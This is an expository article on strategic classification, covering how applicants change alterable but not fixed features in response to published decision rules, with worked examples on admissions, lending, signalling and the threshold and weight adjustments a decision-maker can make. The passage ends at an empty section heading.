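# Strategic classification when some features can be changed and others cannot

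## The decision-maker, the applicant and the features each controls

Strategic classification is the study of decision rules when the people being judged know the rule and can change some of what it measures. Colleges, lenders, employers and benefit offices accept or reject people based on recorded facts, so applicants have a reason to make their records look better. Some features are easier to change than others. An applicant can raise a test score within weeks by taking a preparation course but cannot change last year's grades. Economists have written about the difference between features people can change and those they can't since the 1970s, mostly in work on hiring and welfare. Computer scientists took up the subject around 2010, when they began to study what happens to a rule fitted to past data once people learn what is in it.

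### A college with two numbers

Suppose a college knows each applicant's past grades and test score. These are the applicant's *features*, the recorded facts about a person that the decision uses. The college gives points for each, adds them up and admits everyone whose total reaches 150. A rule that compares a weighted sum of features with a threshold is a *linear classifier*. In this one, a grade point and a test point have the same weight.

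The college first announces the rule. Applicants read it and respond, and the college then applies the rule to what they submit. The college's success depends on how many of those decisions are right. Economists call this a leader-follower or Stackelberg game, after Heinrich von Stackelberg, who used it to describe a dominant firm and its smaller rivals.

Each applicant starts with a *natural value* on each feature, the value it would have if the rule gave the applicant no reason to change it. Suppose for simplicity that natural totals predict graduation perfectly, so that students at 150 or above will graduate and the rest will not. The college would then make no mistakes on old records from years when nobody knew the rule.

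Suppose applicants can now respond to the rule. A place is worth 1 to everyone, in a unit that covers both effort and money, and each extra test point costs 0.1. This is the *manipulation cost*, the cost of moving a feature away from its natural value. An applicant with 82 for grades and 62 on the test has a total of 144. Six more test points cost 0.6 and secure a place worth 1, so the applicant adds exactly six, since a seventh would cost more and add nothing. An applicant with a total of 134 would need sixteen more points, at a cost of 1.6, and so changes nothing. Each has made a *best response*, the change that gives a person the highest benefit minus cost under the given rule. The college therefore admits everyone whose natural total is above 140, and it is wrong about all those between 140 and 150.

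In this example the test score is an *alterable feature*, which a person can change at some cost after learning the rule. Grades are a *fixed feature*, which a person cannot change in the time available, and this is usually represented by an infinite manipulation cost. *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation* (Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan, 2018) uses the same two features. A student may raise a score on the SAT, the American college entrance test, by taking preparation courses, but cannot change the previous year's grades.

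The order of moves implicitly assumes *commitment*, the college's ability to keep to its announced rule even when the data would favour another. This is a strong assumption. Everyone who manipulates lands on exactly 150, so an admissions officer looking through the finished applications would see many at that number and know that most of them started lower. The officer would be tempted to reject them. If applicants foresaw this, they would aim for a different number, which would change the game. A statute or a published formula can supply commitment, but an admissions committee that reads each file with discretion may have very little.

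### The same game at a lender

A lender's rule might use a borrower's credit card balance and length of credit history. The borrower can pay down the balance this month but cannot control how fast the credit history lengthens.

The lender cares about repayment, and a lower card balance may or may not make that more likely. A borrower who takes a two-week loan from a relative, clears the card before the lender looks and then runs the balance up again is as likely to default as before. This is *manipulation*, a change in the feature without a change in what the lender wants to predict. A borrower who cuts spending and owes less for good is more likely to repay, so that change is an *improvement*. Sundaram, Vullikanti and colleagues (2020) make the same distinction in *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification*, between changes that leave a person's true label alone and changes that alter it.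 Most models in the field allow only manipulation, and their results depend on that assumption. Hu and colleagues, for instance, assume that test preparation adds nothing to a student's readiness for college, though they grant that the courses expose students to some of the content.

Borrowers also differ in *gaming ability*, meaning how easily a person can manipulate their features. Someone with savings or a willing relative can easily pay off the card, while someone with neither cannot. Hu and colleagues model this by dividing the population into an advantaged and a disadvantaged group and assuming that any change is at least as hard for the disadvantaged group. When gaming ability varies, two borrowers who present the same balance may have started from very different ones, and the lender cannot tell who started from which.

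Lenders update their rules by *retraining*, which means refitting the rule to data that people have already altered in response to the last one. This year's records contain balances that borrowers paid down to qualify for a loan, so a low balance now predicts repayment less well than it used to. The lender adjusts the rule, borrowers adjust to the new rule, and the next year's records shift again. The lender can instead use a *strategy-robust rule*, which it fits to the features as people will alter them rather than as they stand in the training data. To build one, the lender has to know, at least roughly, how much money or effort each change takes.

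### Signals, indices and tags

The division of features into alterable and fixed goes back at least to Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973). An employer cannot see how productive an applicant will be, so it judges by visible characteristics such as education, previous work, race, sex and criminal record. Spence called the characteristics that an applicant can change *signals* and those that an applicant cannot change *indices*, terms he borrowed from the political scientist Robert Jervis. Education is a signal, since people can get more of it by spending money and time. Race and sex are indices. Age is also an index because, although it changes, the applicant cannot control it. The paper is about hiring, but Spence thought the same analysis would apply to admissions, promotions and consumer credit.

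Spence's main result is that a feature can remain informative even when people change it purely for show. Suppose half the workers have a productivity of 1 and half a productivity of 2, and education doesn't affect either. A unit of education costs the less productive workers 1 and the more productive workers one half. The employer pays a wage of 2 to anyone with at least y* units and a wage of 1 to everyone else. If y* is above 1, the less productive workers don't get the education, because it would cost them more than the extra wage of 1. The more productive workers still get it as long as y* is below 2. Any cut-off between 1 and 2 therefore sorts the workers perfectly. This works because education costs less for the workers the employer wants. If it cost both groups the same, they would all make the same choice, and the employer would learn nothing from education.

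If half the population belongs to each group, an employer who ignored education would pay everyone 1.5. When education sorts the workers, even the more productive ones end up with less than 1.5 after subtracting the cost of their schooling.

Indices can also affect how much education an applicant needs. Spence supposed that men and women had identical productivity and identical education costs, so an employer could learn nothing from sex alone. If the employer nonetheless judges each sex by its own past record, the education cut-offs for the two can settle at different levels, for instance 1.1 units for men and 1.9 for women. They can stay there indefinitely because each cut-off produces the data that confirm it.

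This reasoning rests on a feedback loop in which the employer's beliefs set wages, wages shape what people study, and the productivity of the people hired confirms or corrects the beliefs. An equilibrium is a set of beliefs that the loop leaves unchanged. In the vocabulary above, it is a resting point of retraining, and the employer has not committed to a wage schedule. Such a resting point can be bad. In one of Spence's cases, the employer pays everyone the average and would pay more only for an amount of education that no worker finds worth getting. Nobody studies, so the employer never sees evidence that would correct its beliefs. If it had committed to a different wage schedule, it would have told the two groups apart perfectly.

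Five years later, Akerlof (1978), in *The economics of “tagging” as applied to the optimal income tax*, argued for relying on features that people cannot easily change. If a benefit depends on income alone and is generous to people with no earnings, the state must either pay it to nearly everyone or withdraw it quickly as earnings rise, and quick withdrawal leaves poor workers with little of each extra dollar they earn. Akerlof proposed that the state "tag" groups who are needy on average and give them their own tax schedule, so that members can receive a lot while marginal tax rates stay fairly low. The scheme depends on outsiders being unable to join. *Why do we Redistribute so Much but Tag so Little?* (Weinzierl, 2012) explains that tags work because they carry information about earning ability and are "hard to modify"; a tag that people can easily mimic distorts their behaviour and fails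 to redistribute.

Akerlof's examples of tags are age, employment status and having a woman as head of the household. Only age is wholly outside a person's control, since people can leave a job and couples can separate. Yet Leach (2003), in *Redistributing Income through Tagging and Targeting*, describes Akerlof's tags without qualification as "nonmanipulable characteristics". Akerlof himself was aware of the problem. The first drawback he listed for tagging was the "perverse incentives" to acquire the tag, and he counted it as a merit of a plain income-based scheme that some versions give families no reason to split up for a larger payment.

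A feature that is hard to change may still be unacceptable to use. The logic of tagging implies that governments should tax by height, sex and race, because these correlate with earnings and people cannot readily change them, but hardly any government does. Weinzierl argues that this is because most people also want taxpayers to bear equal sacrifices, and a tax on height takes more from a tall person than from a short one with the same ability to earn.

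### From markets to learned rules

Spence's employer and Akerlof's tax office reason about groups whose averages they know. A bank or a spam filter instead uses an algorithm to fit a rule to past cases, and the standard theory of such algorithms assumes that future cases will resemble past ones. *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems* (Brückner and Scheffer, 2011) drops this assumption for email, because spammers write new messages with the filter in mind. It models the filter's designer as the leader in a Stackelberg game and the spammer as the follower.

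In *Strategic Classification*, Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015) extended the game to people whose interests are not entirely opposed to the decision-maker's. A college and a good student, for example, both gain when the student is admitted. Their opening example is a school that learns from its data that children from homes with many books do well. If the school favours such children, parents who hear of the rule can buy books cheaply and leave them unread. They considered secrecy a poor defence because rules leak, outsiders can infer them from the decisions, and the law sometimes requires disclosure.

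Hardt and colleagues call the players Jury and Contestant. A person has natural features x, and h(x) is the correct decision about that person. Jury publishes a rule f, and c(x, y) is the cost of presenting features y in place of x. Decisions are +1 for accept and −1 for reject. Contestant picks the y that maximizes f(y) − c(x, y). Going from −1 to +1 is a gain of 2, so a rejected person moves only if some accepted position costs less than 2 to reach, and an indifferent person stays put. Jury's score is the probability that f(y), the decision on the features people present, equals h(x), the correct decision on their original features. In the more realistic version, Jury does not know h and has only a sample of labelled cases, but still knows c. An algorithm is strategy-robust if, with high probability, it finds a rule whose score is within a small margin of the best that any rule could reach.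 This remains the standard formulation. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026), a study of predictions that change the data they are about, takes its definition of strategic classification from Hardt and colleagues.

This model can represent a difference between a test score and a grade only through the cost function c. Hardt and colleagues give an efficient algorithm for a class of costs they call separable. In the simplest case, each set of features x has a number g(x), and moving from x to y costs g(y) − g(x), or nothing if g(y) is lower. The algorithm accepts everyone for whom g is above a cut-off. Such costs suit books, but Sundaram and colleagues point out that they suit transcripts badly, because moving between any two sets of features must be free in at least one direction. Suppose one student has a grade average of 85 and an SAT score of 1500, and another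 has 95 and 1300. Under separable costs, one of them could match the other's features for nothing, when in fact each would have to work for it. Hu and colleagues make a similar complaint about a model that ranks people on a single scale of likelihood, since students cannot trade extracurricular activities for SAT points.

### How long a feature stays fixed

A feature is fixed, for practical purposes, when changing it costs more than acceptance is worth. Giving it an infinite cost in a model is convenient but not necessary. In the game of Hardt and colleagues, nobody makes a change that costs 2 or more, so a cost of 2 and an infinite cost produce identical behaviour. Spence noticed this in credit markets. People can buy houses, which makes home ownership a potential signal to lenders, but no one buys a house to get a loan on better terms, so ownership behaves like an index. Whether a feature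 is fixed therefore depends on the stakes as well as on the feature. A change that is not worth making for a store card may be worth making for a mortgage.

A feature that people can change may also fail as a signal if it can be changed only in fixed amounts. In Spence's example, if education came only in blocks of one or three units, one unit would be too little to distinguish the productive workers, and three would cost them more than they gained from the higher wage.

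Whether a feature is fixed depends most of all on the time between the day people learn the rule and the day it applies to them. Spence put criminal and service records among the indices because nobody can alter them "retrospectively", though a person might once have avoided every entry. Grades are likewise fixed for this year's applicant, but a fourteen-year-old has years to study harder or, less usefully to the college, to pick easier courses. A borrower cannot lengthen a credit history this month, but an eighteen-year-old who has heard that lenders reward long histories can open an account early. If a college announces a formula in the autumn and uses it that winter, applicants can change only their test scores. If it keeps the same formula for a decade, later applicants will have had time to work on everything in it.

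The college in the example is still admitting students it would rather refuse. It could raise the threshold above 150 points, or keep it at 150 and count each test point for less than a grade point, because applicants can buy test points but not grade points. It could also leave the rule alone if the errors are few or if every remedy would exclude students who deserve a place. When one feature is easier to change than another, does the best rule have different weights, a different threshold, or neither?

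## How fixed features redirect what applicants change

The college must predict what applicants will do under each rule it might announce before it can choose its weights and threshold. In the example above, applicants could change only the test score, so they just had to decide whether the extra points were worth the effort. Someone who can change several features must also decide how to divide the effort among them.

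### The cheapest way to reach the threshold

Suppose the rule gives feature j a weight w_j and accepts everyone whose weighted total reaches the threshold. An applicant's natural total is g points short, and acceptance is worth B. Changing feature j by d_j costs c_j d_j²/2, so each further unit of change costs more than the last, and c_j sets how steeply the cost rises.

The applicant gains nothing by going past the threshold and so looks for the cheapest changes that add exactly g points. At the margin, a unit of feature j costs c_j d_j and earns w_j points, so each point costs c_j d_j/w_j. If a point were cheaper through one feature than through another, the applicant could save by shifting effort to the cheaper one. The cheapest plan therefore makes the price of a point the same for every feature. Call that price λ. Then d_j = λw_j/c_j, and because the changes must add up to g points,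 λΣ(w_k²/c_k) = g. Solving for λ gives the best response:

- Change in feature j: g(w_j/c_j) / Σ(w_k²/c_k)
- Total cost: g² / (2Σ(w_k²/c_k))
- Widest gap worth closing: √(2BΣ(w_k²/c_k)), where the total cost equals B

A fixed feature has an infinite c_j, so it adds nothing to either sum, and nobody changes it. It still counts towards the applicant's total, so it helps determine the gap. Ebrahimi, Vaccaro and Naghizadeh (2024), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification*, derive the same division of effort from a cost without the ½. Omitting the ½ changes only the constants in the cost and the widest gap.

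Now take a rule with a weight of 1 on both grades and test scores. Let both costs be 1 and a place be worth ½, and suppose an applicant who is indifferent goes ahead. For someone who is 1 short, the formulas give:

| | Both features alterable | Only the test alterable |
|---|---|---|
| Change in grades | 0.5 | 0 |
| Change in test score | 0.5 | 1 |
| Cost | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Widest gap worth closing | 1.41 | 1 |

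On a graph with grades on the horizontal axis and test scores on the vertical axis, the threshold is a line that slopes down at 45 degrees. The applicant can reach any point within a circle of radius 1 around their natural features. The shortest route to the line meets it at a right angle and raises both features equally. If grades are fixed, the circle shrinks to a vertical segment, and the applicant has to take a longer route straight up. If one feature is easier to change than the other, the circle becomes an ellipse that stretches furthest in the direction of the easier feature.

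When applicants cannot change their grades, fewer of them therefore move across the threshold, and those who do distort their test scores more. An applicant who is 1.2 short would have changed both features at a cost of 0.36, but now faces a cost of 0.72 and gives up. An applicant who is 0.8 short still crosses, but adds 0.8 to the test score instead of 0.4.

In general, freezing feature i multiplies every other change, and the total cost, by A/(A − w_i²/c_i), where A is the original Σ(w_k²/c_k). The other changes therefore stay in the same proportions to one another. Because the weight is squared, freezing a feature with a small weight has little effect.

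This redirection happens because the applicant has a threshold to reach. Suppose instead that every extra point is worth b, perhaps because a lender lowers the interest rate a little for each point. The applicant then raises feature j until its marginal cost equals its marginal benefit, which gives d_j = bw_j/c_j. No other feature appears in that formula, so if grades become fixed, the applicant does as much test preparation as before and ends up with a lower total.

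### When every point costs the same

In the earlier college example, each test point cost 0.1 however many the applicant had already added. When costs are linear like this, raising the score by one point through feature j always costs c_j/w_j, so the applicant puts the whole change into the feature with the highest w_j/c_j. Hu and colleagues call this a "bang for your buck" principle. If feature k has the highest ratio, the applicant closes a gap of g by changing feature k by g/w_k, at a cost of gc_k/w_k, and can close gaps of up to Bw_k/c_k. If two features tie for the highest ratio, any mixture of them is equally good.

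If applicants can no longer change the feature that raises their score most for a given effort, they put all their effort into the next best one. Suppose a college gives equal weight to a test and an essay, and a point on the essay takes four times as much effort to gain as a point on the test. If effort grows in proportion to the points gained, everyone works on the test. If the college accepts only scores from tests taken before it announced the rule, everyone works on the essay instead, and the largest shortfall an applicant would find worth making up falls to a quarter of what it was. Fixing the essay instead would have changed nothing, since nobody was working on it.

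Under quadratic costs, with c = 1 for the test and c = 4 for the essay, applicants put 80% of the change into the test and 20% into the essay, because the first small improvement to an essay has almost no cost. Freezing the essay raises the change in the test score from 0.8g to g, so the college could make the test less reliable by freezing a feature that hardly anyone seemed to be gaming.

With linear costs, and counting only upward changes, Hu and colleagues show that the points an applicant can reach form a triangle on the graph. One corner is the applicant's natural features, and the other two are the furthest the applicant can go by changing one feature alone. A straight threshold that just touches the triangle normally does so at a corner where only one feature has changed. If the reachable points form a circle or an ellipse instead, the threshold touches it at a point where both features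 have changed.

Applicants choose this way whether or not the changes make them more qualified. *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (2026) assumes that costs are linear and that raising a feature never makes a person less qualified, and applicants in its model still pick the most cost-effective feature. Chen, Wang and Liu (2020) study costs that are closer to quadratic in *Linear Classifiers that Encourage Constructive Adaptation*. They prove that if a rule gives any weight to a feature people can manipulate, almost everyone who responds to the rule will manipulate that feature at least a little.

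Real costs probably lie between the two. Later in their paper, Ebrahimi and colleagues use a schedule in which each of the first four hours of work on a feature adds 5 points, each of the next four adds 2.5 and each later hour adds 1. Under this schedule, an applicant would work on one feature for a while and then switch to another. Measurement is needed to find which shape describes people best, and a later section reports a field experiment that estimated the cost of changing each behaviour.

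### When changing one feature affects the cost of another

So far, the cost of raising a test score has not depended on what else the applicant does. In practice, a tutor may help with both the test and the essay, or time spent on one may leave less for the other. Chen and colleagues represent these interactions with a matrix that has an entry for each pair of alterable features and leaves out fixed ones. *Causal Strategic Classification* (2023) uses a similar cost, and its conditions allow some combinations of changes to have zero cost.

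With two features, a simple version of the cost is (d₁² + d₂² + 2τd₁d₂)/2. If τ is negative, raising both features costs less than the sum of raising each alone, and if τ is positive, it costs more. With equal weights of 1 and a gap of 1, the applicant still changes each feature by 0.5, but the cost is now (1 + τ)/4. At τ = −0.5 it is 0.125, half what it would be without the interaction. Chen and colleagues prove more generally that, for any cost matrix and any linear rule with at least one nonzero weight, some interaction between features lowers the cost of acceptance for everyone.

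If one of the two features is fixed, the interaction disappears and the cost is 0.5 whatever τ is. Fixing one feature quadruples the cost when τ is −0.5 but raises it by only a third when τ is 0.5. A college that wants to discourage manipulation therefore gains most by fixing features that applicants improve together.

When features compete, an applicant can do best by letting one get worse even though it counts in their favour. Let the test have a weight of 1 and the essay a weight of 0.2, and let τ be 0.5. The best response to a gap of 1 is to raise the test score by 1.07 and let the essay get worse by 0.36. Neglecting the essay makes test preparation easier, which more than makes up for the lost points. If the essay were fixed, the applicant would raise the test score by 1, at a cost of 0.5 instead of 0.45.

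### Limits and lists of possible changes

Many features have a maximum. Suppose both features can be changed at the original costs, but the applicant's test score is only 0.3 below the top mark. The applicant raises it by 0.3 and makes up the other 0.7 through grades, at a total cost of 0.29 rather than 0.25 without the maximum. Once a feature reaches its maximum, it behaves like a fixed one. If grades were also fixed, this applicant could not get in, however much a place was worth.

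*Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification* (2018) gives a method for finding people in this position. The method starts with a list of the changes each person can make to each feature. A feature is immutable if nobody can change it, and conditionally immutable if some people can't. Holding a degree is conditionally immutable, since someone without a degree can earn one but someone with a degree can't give it back. The method then searches for a combination of allowed changes that would reverse a person's rejection. If it finds none, this proves that the person has no way to be accepted under the rule.

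A *manipulation graph* extends the idea of a list and drops the cost formula. Each node is a complete set of features, and an arrow from one node to another means that a person with the first set can present the second. A rejected applicant who has an arrow to an accepted node follows it, and everyone else keeps their current features. A fixed feature needs no special treatment, because no arrow leads to a node with a different value for it. The graph suits changes that come in whole steps. *Learnability Gaps of Strategic Classification* (Cohen, Mansour and colleagues, 2024) includes retaking the SAT and moving to another school among its examples. In its simplest form, though, the graph treats every available change as worth making, so it can't represent people who decide against a change because it would take too much money or effort.

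Cohen and colleagues show that when a decision-maker knows the graph and each applicant has at most k arrows, or possible moves, the number of examples it needs to learn a rule grows roughly with the logarithm of k. If applicants can change five yes-or-no features in any combination, each has 31 possible moves. Fixing two of those features leaves 7 moves and cuts the logarithm by a little under half.

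Applicants also differ in their ability to game the rule, and the college may not know which changes each one can make. *Strategic Classification under Unknown Personalized Manipulation* (Shao, Blum and Montasser, 2023) compares two versions of this problem. In the first, applicants differ only in how far they can move. If some rule on the college's list makes no mistakes, and the college sees each applicant's natural features before it chooses a rule and the altered ones afterwards, it can find a good rule after a number of mistakes that grows with the logarithm of the list's length. In the second, each applicant's set of possible changes can have any shape, and in the worst case the number of mistakes can grow with the length of the list itself. This suggests that the college's task is harder when applicants differ in which features they can change than when they differ only in how much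 they can change them.

### Curved boundaries

Under a linear rule, everyone who responds moves in the same direction. If the effort of a change is measured by straight-line distance, that direction is at right angles to the boundary. If people will move up to a distance α, the rule ends up accepting everyone on or above a parallel line that lies α below the boundary.

Many lenders and employers use rules with curved boundaries. *Strategic Classification with Non-Linear Classifiers* (Trachtenberg and Rosenfeld, 2025) shows how these boundaries change shape when each person moves to the nearest accepted point, since the direction of that point depends on where the person starts. Suppose α is the farthest anyone will move. A rule that accepts everyone inside a circle of radius r ends up accepting everyone who started within r + α of the centre. If the rule instead rejects everyone inside the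 circle and accepts everyone outside it, the rejected circle shrinks to radius r − α, and it vanishes when r is less than α.

Both cases follow from their general formula. The boundary's curvature, κ, is 1 divided by the radius of the circle that fits it best. It is positive where the accepted side is inside the curve and negative where the rejected side is. After people respond, the curvature becomes κ/(1 + ακ). A straight line has zero curvature and stays straight. Bulges in the accepted region become gentler and dents become sharper, except that dents with a radius smaller than α disappear.

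Some outcomes are therefore impossible under any rule. For example, no rule can end up accepting only the people inside a circle with a radius smaller than α, because anyone near enough to an accepted point will move there. Neural networks can approximate almost any boundary when people don't change their features, but Trachtenberg and Rosenfeld show that they lose this ability once people respond to the rule. In the worst case, where each accepted person has rejected people close by on every side, a rule that classified the old records perfectly can do no better than giving everyone the more common answer.

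Another simulation used random polynomial boundaries of degree 1 to 10. When people could move only a little, the boundary after they responded was about as complicated as before. When they could move farther, it became more complicated because its dents sharpened into kinks. When they could move very far, the high-degree boundaries became simpler again because the movement erased most of the boundaries' detail.

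These results assume that everyone can change every feature equally easily. A fixed feature can remove much of the distortion. Suppose a college requires a test score of at least t(x) from an applicant whose grades are x, where t can be any curve. If applicants can change only their test scores and will raise them by up to α, the college accepts everyone whose natural score is at least t(x) − α. This shifts the boundary down by α without changing its shape. Suppose instead the college sets separate minimums for grades and test scores, so that the boundary has a corner. If applicants can change both, both effective minimums fall and the corner becomes rounded, but if grades are fixed, only the test minimum falls and the corner stays sharp.

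Curved rules raise the separate question of whether a decision-maker can still learn a good rule from examples. The survey *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025) reports that work on manipulation graphs essentially shows that any learnable type of rule remains learnable when people manipulate their features. Trachtenberg and Rosenfeld guessed that the same would hold when people can change their features continuously, at a cost that behaves like a distance.

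Filmus, Moran and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic PAC Learnability via Geometric Definability*, disproved the guess using a single feature that everyone can change by the same amount. In their construction, each rule accepts only a few isolated values and no two rules share a value, so the rules are easy to tell apart. Once people can move a short distance, the rules together can produce every possible pattern of acceptances and rejections, so no number of examples is enough to choose among them. No real college would write such rules, and Filmus and colleagues also prove that learning remains possible whenever ordinary arithmetic, exponentials and logarithms are enough to describe both the rules and the possible changes.

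### People who do not choose the best response

This all assumes that applicants know the weights and calculate correctly. Ebrahimi and colleagues model applicants who misjudge the weights by replacing the true weights in the formulas with the perceived ones. These applicants put too much effort into features whose importance they overestimate, and they may stop short of the threshold or go further than necessary. Some who could have passed don't try, and others try even though they had no chance or already met the threshold.

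In September 2024, 100 Americans took part in an experiment to test this. Each participant saw a bar chart of the weights in an admissions algorithm and advised a relative on how to divide ten hours of preparation. Some saw two features, a résumé and a cover letter, and others saw an interview and a LinkedIn profile as well. When the weights were equal, 35 of 52 people recommended an optimal split. When they were unequal, only 6 of 48 did. With two unequal features, people gave the more important one 2.1 hours too few on average, and with four they gave the most important one 4.1 hours too few. The advice was hypothetical, and people competing for a real place might take more care. But the participants saw an accurate chart of the weights, and most applicants don't.

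An applicant who can change only one feature can't choose the wrong one, but can still misjudge how much to change it. Holding some features fixed should therefore bring people closer to the best response. The survey results are consistent with this, since people did worse with four features than with two, but the survey didn't test it directly because every feature could be changed.

Applicants may also ask a chatbot for advice. In *How Strategic Agents Respond*, Xie, Rauch and Zhang (2025) simulated 1,000 people in each of five settings, each with one fixed feature, either age or sex. The simulated people followed advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, which did not see the rule. In the hiring simulation, the theoretical best response put almost all the effort into computer skills. GPT-5 recommended about two-thirds as much effort on skills and added a good deal on education. For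 loans, the theoretical best response favoured taking out more real estate loans, a quirk of the fitted rule that nobody could guess without seeing it. GPT-5 sensibly suggested paying down debt, but this raised the average score by only 0.002, compared with 0.095 for the theoretical response.

For law school, the simulation treated undergraduate grades and the admission test as equally easy to change. GPT-5 put nearly all the effort into the test, perhaps because most applicants' grades are already settled. If so, its allocation reflected which features are fixed more accurately than the simulation did.

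*Beyond Rational Illusion* (Lv, Mao and colleagues, 2026) changes the best response in a different way, using prospect theory, a psychological account of how people make risky choices. Its applicants don't know the rule and act on a belief about their chance of acceptance. They overrate small chances and underrate large ones, and they judge their own starting position only roughly, as a student might guess at a mark "around 70–80". They also feel losses more keenly than gains, and they count the effort of changing a feature as a loss.

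Loss aversion alone makes a large difference to how far applicants will go. By default, Lv and colleagues count a loss 2.25 times as heavily as a gain. Multiplying the costs in the two-feature example by 2.25 reduces the widest gap worth closing from 1.41 to 0.94 when both features are alterable, and from 1 to 0.67 when only the test is. The division of effort between features stays the same. These biases affect whether people respond and how far they go, but when the rule is linear, none of them affects how people divide their effort, because the lowest-cost way to reach a given total doesn't change. Misjudged weights, however, do affect which features people change.

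A decision-maker who expects textbook best responses can then reject qualified people, if it raises its threshold to guard against manipulation that many applicants don't attempt, or accept unqualified people, if some applicants manipulate more than it expected. Lv and colleagues trained a rule on credit data, assuming that people respond rationally. It correctly classified 76.1% of simulated applicants who did so and 69.5% of those with the biases. A rule trained to expect the biases correctly classified 82.4% of the biased applicants. The simulated applicants had the same kinds of bias that the second rule was built to expect, so the comparison measures how much accuracy is lost by predicting responses wrongly, but gives little evidence of how common the biases are among real borrowers.

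## When the best classifier changes its threshold and when it changes its weights

Suppose a college knows that applicants can be coached for a test. If every applicant faces the same known costs and no feature has a maximum, the college can keep its weights, including the weight on the test, and raise its threshold by the largest score gap that applicants find worth closing. It then accepts exactly the people it would have accepted if nobody had manipulated their features.

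### Keeping the weights and raising the threshold

Suppose the college wants to accept everyone whose natural total is at least t. Let G be the widest gap worth closing under its weights, and assume that an indifferent applicant closes the gap. The college announces a threshold of t + G.

- An applicant with a natural total of t or more is at most G points short, so closing the gap is worth the cost and the college accepts them.
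- An applicant with a natural total below t is more than G points short, so they don't try and the college rejects them.

In the original example, a place is worth 1 and each test point costs 0.1, so G is 10. The college announces a threshold of 160 and admits everyone with a natural total of at least 150. It no longer admits the applicants between 140 and 150 who used to get in by mistake.

*One-Shot Strategic Classification Under Unknown Costs* (Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld, 2023) proves this for a broad family of costs that depend on how people change their features but not on where they start. The threshold shift preserves a rule's errors, however many it makes. If a rule misclassifies 8% of people on their natural features, the shifted rule misclassifies 8% after they respond.

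The proof requires only that G be the same for everyone, whichever features people can change. In the earlier example with quadratic costs, G was 1.41 when applicants could change both features and 1 when they could change only the test. If grades become fixed, the college should therefore lower its announced threshold by 0.41 and keep the same weights. A difference in how easily people can change two features does not by itself justify changing their weights.

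### What qualified applicants pay

When the threshold is 160, an applicant with a natural total of 150 has to add ten test points to get in, at a cost of 1, which equals the full value of the place. With a threshold of 150, the same applicant would get in without adding any points.

Milli, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, call the average of these costs the *social burden*. For each person who deserves acceptance, they take the lowest cost of meeting the rule, whether or not the person would choose to pay it, and then average over all such people. Suppose the natural totals of qualified applicants are evenly spread from 150 to 170:

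| Announced threshold | Unqualified applicants accepted | Social burden |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | Natural totals from 140 to 150 | 0 |
| 155 | Natural totals from 145 to 150 | 0.06 |
| 160 | None | 0.25 |

The first five points of the increase remove half of the band of mistakes and impose a quarter of the burden. A college that cares about the burden on its applicants might stop at five points.

Milli and colleagues prove that this conflict is general when costs depend only on how likely a person is to succeed. In their model, people incur a cost only when they make themselves look more likely to succeed. As the threshold rises above the level that would be best without manipulation, the social burden rises and accuracy improves up to a peak. The usual solution to the game is the threshold at that peak, which has the highest burden of all the thresholds worth considering. They also find that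 the burden can fall more heavily on disadvantaged groups and that this difference grows as the institution becomes more accurate.

The definition is awkward when some features are fixed. If a rule rejects even one qualified applicant because of last year's grades, no amount of money would get that applicant in, so the average cost is infinite. Milli and colleagues mention another measure that stays finite in this case, the average benefit minus cost that qualified people receive.

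The burden can also be a reason to change the weights. If the college halves the weight on the test, G falls from 10 to 5, and only qualified applicants within five points of the line bear any burden. The new weights may predict graduation less well, but Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld point out that a different rule could be about as accurate and burden people less.

### When the test has a maximum score

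The threshold shift can fail if applicants cannot raise their scores far enough. Suppose the test has a top mark of 100. An applicant with 55 for grades and 95 on the test has a natural total of 150 and deserves a place, but can reach only 155, so a threshold of 160 excludes this applicant.

No other rule can fix this completely. Another applicant, with 55 for grades and 91 on the test, has a natural total of 146 and doesn't deserve a place. Both applicants would find it worthwhile to raise their test score to 100 to get a place, and the weaker applicant can present every record that the stronger one can, so any rule that accepts the stronger applicant also accepts the weaker one. If the test had no maximum score, the college could ask for 105, which only the stronger applicant would find worth reaching.

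### When some applicants can gain more than others

Suppose applicants can still change only their test scores, which again have no maximum, but half of them have tutors. Applicants with tutors can raise their scores by up to 3 points, and the rest by up to 1. If the college could use a separate threshold for each group, it would raise the threshold by 3 for applicants with tutors and by 1 for the others, keep its weights and make no mistakes. Usually it can't, because it doesn't know who has a tutor or because the law forbids separate rules for the two groups.

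If the classifier raises its single threshold by 2 points, it wrongly rejects untutored applicants whose natural totals are up to 1 point above the true line and wrongly accepts tutored applicants whose natural totals are up to 1 point below it.

The college could instead halve the weight on the test. Tutored applicants can then add 1.5 points to their totals and untutored applicants 0.5, so raising the threshold by 1 leaves two bands, each half a point wide. But the rule no longer follows the true line between qualified and unqualified applicants. If the two lines cross at the average test score, an applicant who scores 4 points above average gets credit for only 2 of them.

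The table shows the net effect for two populations. Natural test scores are spread evenly within 2 points of the average in one population and within 5 points in the other. In both, grades are spread evenly over a wide range, and the college raises its threshold by twice the weight on the test. Each entry is the average width, in grade points, of the band in which the rule is wrong.

| Weight on the test | Scores within 2 points of average | Scores within 5 points of average |
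|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.82 |
| 0.5 | 0.63 | 1.3 |
| 0 | 1 | 2.5 |

Halving the weight helps when natural scores vary little compared with what tutoring can add. When the scores vary more, halving it does more harm than good, though a smaller cut still helps.

To see why, consider applicants with the same grades, for whom the rule is just a minimum test score. If qualified applicants have natural scores of at least m, a published minimum of m + 1 is exactly right for untutored applicants and m + 3 is exactly right for tutored ones. Raising the minimum from m + 1 to m + 3 reduces errors among tutored applicants but adds errors among untutored ones, and moving outside that range only adds errors. Changing the weights can't remove this conflict, but it lets the college choose a different compromise at each level of grades.

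For applicants with low grades, m is high and few reach it, so the college does best with a minimum close to m + 3. Most applicants with high grades exceed m, so a minimum close to m + 1 is better for them. The college should therefore demand fewer extra test points as grades rise, by giving grades more weight relative to the test. But the number of extra points can fall by only 2 over the whole range of grades. If the relevant grades span 10 points, the best weight on the test drops from 1 to about 0.8, and if they span 100 points, it drops only to about 0.98.

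### Which group the errors favour

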